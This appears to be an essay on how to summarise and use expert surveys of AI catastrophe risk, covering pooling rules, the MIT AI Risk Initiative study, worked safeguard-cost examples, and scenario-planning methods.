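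| Share of experts at or above set thresholds | 0.1%: nine in ten; 1%: seven in ten; 10%: three in ten | To tell a worried minority from a shared worry |
| Probability of each level of harm | Catastrophe 9.4%, no catastrophe 90.6% | To estimate the expected loss |
| Other pooling rules | Trimmed mean 5.5%, geometric mean of odds 1.4% | To see how much the rule matters |
| Reasons for outlying answers | Statements from the experts who said 0.01% and 50% | To judge whether either knows something the others don't |

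With only ten answers, the percentiles depend on how they are calculated. The table uses the midpoint between the two lowest answers and the midpoint between the two highest, but a common spreadsheet formula would give 0.09% and 27.5%. Organisers should therefore state their method.

Survey organizers should also choose the probability thresholds they report before seeing the answers. "Three in ten experts gave at least a 10% chance" and "seven in ten gave less than 10%" describe the same panel but leave different impressions.

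The fifth row has only two levels because the panel answered a single question about catastrophe. To estimate losses from lesser harms, the organisers would have had to ask about them.

A survey with several questions should keep each person's answers together in the published data. Otherwise other researchers can't multiply each expert's estimates for the steps of a catastrophe before pooling across experts. Organisers should also publish how many people declined to answer. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, the experts wanted an "I don't know" option, which they considered very different from "very low confidence".

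Publishing individual answers reduces experts' privacy. In a ten-person panel, colleagues might easily guess who said 50%, especially from the written reasons. Organisers can remove job titles and countries, and ask experts to approve the wording of their reasons before publication.

### How the MIT study compares

The study by Saeri and colleagues provides part of this list, with public data and an average probability for every level of harm. But for the chance of a catastrophe, the main results give the mean without the median, the percentiles or the share of experts above any threshold. The organisers had already made histograms for the experts, so similar charts for readers should have taken little extra work.

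The published 95% intervals show only how precisely the survey measured the mean, but a reader can use them to estimate how widely the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, the interval around the mean of 21.5% ran from 16.9% to 26.4%. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in this risk rated it, the standard deviation of their answers was about

(26.4 − 16.9) / (2 × 1.96) × √120 ≈ 26.5 percentage points.

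The published interval is far too wide for a panel that broadly agreed. If every expert had answered between 10% and 30%, it would have been less than 4 points wide instead of 9.5. A panel in which three-quarters of the experts said 6% and a quarter said 68% would match the published mean and interval almost exactly. Many other patterns would also fit, but quite possibly most of these experts put the risk below 10%.

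The public charts make this harder to see. Two MIT AI Risk Initiative web pages, *Severity & Concern* and *AI Priority Risk View*, each describe the default bars in one chart as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic". But the experts spread points over the levels instead of choosing one, so the 21.5% bar for dangerous capabilities shows an average probability. A reader could easily take it to mean that about one in five experts predicted a catastrophe. Both pages let readers switch to all five levels, but this view still combines the experts into a single distribution.

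The study also selected written reasons in a way that disadvantages lone dissenters. Saeri and colleagues published three to five excerpts per risk, and one of their criteria was that an excerpt should reflect "a pattern that appeared across multiple experts". This is a sensible way to summarise a panel, but it would exclude a warning that only one person was in a position to give. Readers also can't match excerpts to estimates unless the expert mentioned a number. One expert did, giving governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm and arguing that it leads to racing and unsafe deployment.

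According to the trade publication PPC Land, the study's most quoted finding was that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Burnham's article for business leaders, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, repeats this finding and lists five probabilities of 11% or 12% after mitigation, without giving a range for any of them.

MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) sensibly warns against combining the 18 probabilities, because the categories overlap and the risks may interact. For example, if 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be 10% (if they always occurred together) or 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸, if they were independent). Anyone who needs the overall risk should ask the experts for it directly.

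### When the choice of figure changes the decision

Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 billion, and a $3 billion safeguard would certainly prevent it. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the safeguard, buying the safeguard reduces the expected loss by p × $100 billion, which is more than $3 billion when p is above 3%.

The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $9.4 billion if p is the panel's mean of 9.4%, which makes it well worth buying, but only $1.5 billion if p is the median of 1.5%, which is too little to justify buying it. If the safeguard worked only half the time, p would have to exceed 6% for it to be worth buying, so the mean would still justify the purchase but the trimmed mean of 5.5% would not.

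Other decision rules use the same ten answers differently:

| Rule | Evidence from the panel | Buy? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected loss, using the mean | 9.4% is above 3% | Yes |
| Minimise expected loss, using the median | 1.5% is below 3% | No |
| Follow the majority of experts | Four of ten are above 3% | No |
| Keep the risk below 1%, whatever the cost | The mean and median are both above 1% | Yes |
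| Act if any expert gives at least 10% | The highest answer is 50% | Yes |

The mean is the right figure for minimising expected loss if each expert is equally likely to have the right model. A decision-maker who doubts this can use the individual answers to see how much the doubt matters. Without the expert who said 50%, the other nine average 4.9%, so the safeguard is still worth buying. Without the expert who said 25% as well, the remaining eight average 2.4%, and it no longer is. But if the two most worried experts together have even a 2% chance of being right, the expected risk is

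0.02 × 37.5% + 0.98 × 2.4% = 3.1%,

which is enough to justify the purchase. The decision-maker therefore doesn't need to settle who is right, only whether these two experts deserve almost no weight.

The spread also shows how much it is worth paying to learn more. Assume again that one of the ten experts is right and each is equally likely to be that expert. Buying the safeguard now costs $3 billion. If an investigation could first identify the right expert, the decision-maker would buy the safeguard in four cases out of ten and accept the smaller risks in the other six. The average cost would be

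(4 × $3 billion + $4.21 billion) / 10 = $1.62 billion,

where $4.21 billion is the sum of the expected losses in those six cases. The investigation would therefore be worth up to about $1.4 billion. If all ten experts had said 9.4%, the mean would be the same but learning who was right would be worth nothing. Nobody could calculate this difference from the mean alone.

### Tolerable risk and precaution

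Some organisations set a maximum tolerable risk instead of comparing costs with expected losses. This is reasonable when a loss would be irreversible or would fall on people who never accepted the risk. The choice of pooling rule then affects the decision only if the limit falls between the results that different rules give. The panel's mean, trimmed mean, median and geometric mean of odds all exceed a limit of 0.1%, but only the mean and trimmed mean exceed a limit of 5%.

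Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a "descriptive reference level", not an objective threshold, but they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk-governance frameworks. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a public summary by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, makes the stronger claim that this is true of "most established" frameworks. Saeri and colleagues cite two sources for their claim, both about US agencies that manage dams. They may well be right that regulators would reject a 10% chance of a million deaths. But their catastrophic level also includes a $100 billion loss without any deaths, for which regulators might set a different limit.

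The study's estimates are also uncertain enough to affect such comparisons. Saeri and colleagues write that their results broadly agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". Changing an estimate from 20% to 2%, a tenfold difference, would reverse the decision about the $3 billion safeguard.

Precautionary rules go further and require action on a serious warning even if most experts dismiss it. They protect against ignoring a lone expert who is right, but if any single high estimate can trigger action, the result depends heavily on the size of the panel. If 5% of the experts in a field would give an estimate high enough to trigger action, a random panel of ten has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, while a panel of 100 has a 99% chance. A better rule would also require the expert to give reasons that independent reviewers find credible. Precaution is also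 less helpful when the safeguard itself has serious risks, because the same rule could then forbid the safeguard.

### Can readers handle more than one number?

Readers and journalists usually want a single figure, and a seven-row table is too long for a headline, so the organisers can begin with one sentence that covers most of what matters and put the rest below it. For example: "The experts' average estimate was 9.4%, but half of them said 1% or less and three in ten said at least 10%." The coverage of the "18 of 24" finding shows that organisers have considerable influence over what journalists repeat.

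Replacing numbers with words would make the sentence shorter but less clear. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, asked people what they understood by "probable", "plausible" and "surprising". People clearly distinguished surprising outcomes from the others, but some barely distinguished probable outcomes from plausible ones. A summary that calls an AI catastrophe "plausible" could therefore lead some readers to think it likely.

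Organisers could test their summaries before publication. They might show each official the mean, the median or the longer sentence, chosen at random, then ask how many experts put the risk above 10% and whether the $3 billion safeguard is worth buying.

A more serious objection is that people can use a wide range of estimates to justify whatever they already wanted. An official who opposes the safeguard can quote the median, and one who supports it can quote the mean or the highest answer. Publishing one number doesn't prevent this, because the organisers then choose which number to publish. A rule that decision-makers commit to before they see the results would help more.

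Even a very wide distribution does not support every policy. If the safeguard cost $50 million, the estimates of nine of the ten experts would justify buying it. If it cost $30 billion, only one expert's estimate would justify it, and the mean estimate would not. The disagreement matters most for safeguards priced between these two amounts.

### Scenarios without probabilities

Scenario planners often leave out probabilities. In a common method called Intuitive Logics, a group lists the forces that could affect an issue and draws diagrams of how they influence each other. For each diagram, the group imagines two extreme but plausible outcomes. It then picks the two diagrams whose outcomes seem most uncertain and important, combines those outcomes into four possible futures, and writes a story about each.

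Derbyshire and colleagues argue that probabilities draw attention to what people already know. Experts may give an extreme outcome a low probability because they know too little about how it could happen, and a decision-maker who sees only the number might dismiss the outcome. They suspected that asking for "plausible" outcomes would not help, since people judge plausibility by past experience too. They proposed asking for "surprising" outcomes instead.

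They tested this online with 264 non-experts who had university degrees. Each participant saw diagrams of the factors that affect Covid deaths in England and house prices in the UK, and a recent figure for each. The researchers then asked for a high and a low future value that would be surprising, plausible or probable, depending on the group. For house prices, the average gap between the two values was £174,000 to £213,000 in the "surprising" groups, £83,000 to £100,000 in the "plausible" groups and £66,000 to £85,000 in the "probable" groups.

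The results for Covid deaths were less convincing. Among people who saw a simple diagram, the average gap was about 40,000 deaths with "surprising" and 4,000 with "plausible", but the standard deviation in the "surprising" group was 124,000, so a few enormous answers probably account for much of the difference. Among those who saw a complex diagram, the average gap was slightly smaller with "surprising" than with "plausible". The experiment also measured how extreme the answers were, not their accuracy. In real scenario planning, experts work in groups for days, and group discussion might strengthen or remove the effect.

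Asking experts to name possible surprises takes little effort and can reveal tail scenarios that a questionnaire would otherwise leave out. Pooling rules can't recover these scenarios if the survey never asks about them.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, used a different method for a set of AI scenarios it completed in 2025. Its team chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI greatly speeds up AI research, which gives 512 possible combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with feedback from 20 experts. They decided against giving each scenario a likelihood because they wanted policymakers to think about every possibility and the decisions that could lead to it.

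The experts' feedback persuaded the team that an AI arms race might lead to a long standoff instead of a war, so they wrote both endings. A survey that asked only for the probability of a catastrophe would not have revealed that distinction, which could matter to a government because it might prepare for the two outcomes very differently.

But leaving out the numbers doesn't remove judgments about probability. The team still had to decide which combinations were too implausible to keep, and readers can't tell whether that meant a 5% chance or one in a million. The team also left out futures in which powerful, freely available AI models cause no large-scale misuse, explaining that this was "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. A reader who treated the scenarios as a fair sample of possible futures would overestimate the danger from such models.

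Stories can also make their outcomes seem more likely. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who observed that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can think of ways it might happen. And without a probability, an official cannot work out whether a $3 billion safeguard against one of the scenarios is worth its price.

Organisers can combine the two methods. They could first ask experts for surprising outcomes, use the answers to write the survey's list of scenarios, and then ask for a probability for each. The list should end with "something else", so that experts can give some probability to outcomes nobody has imagined.
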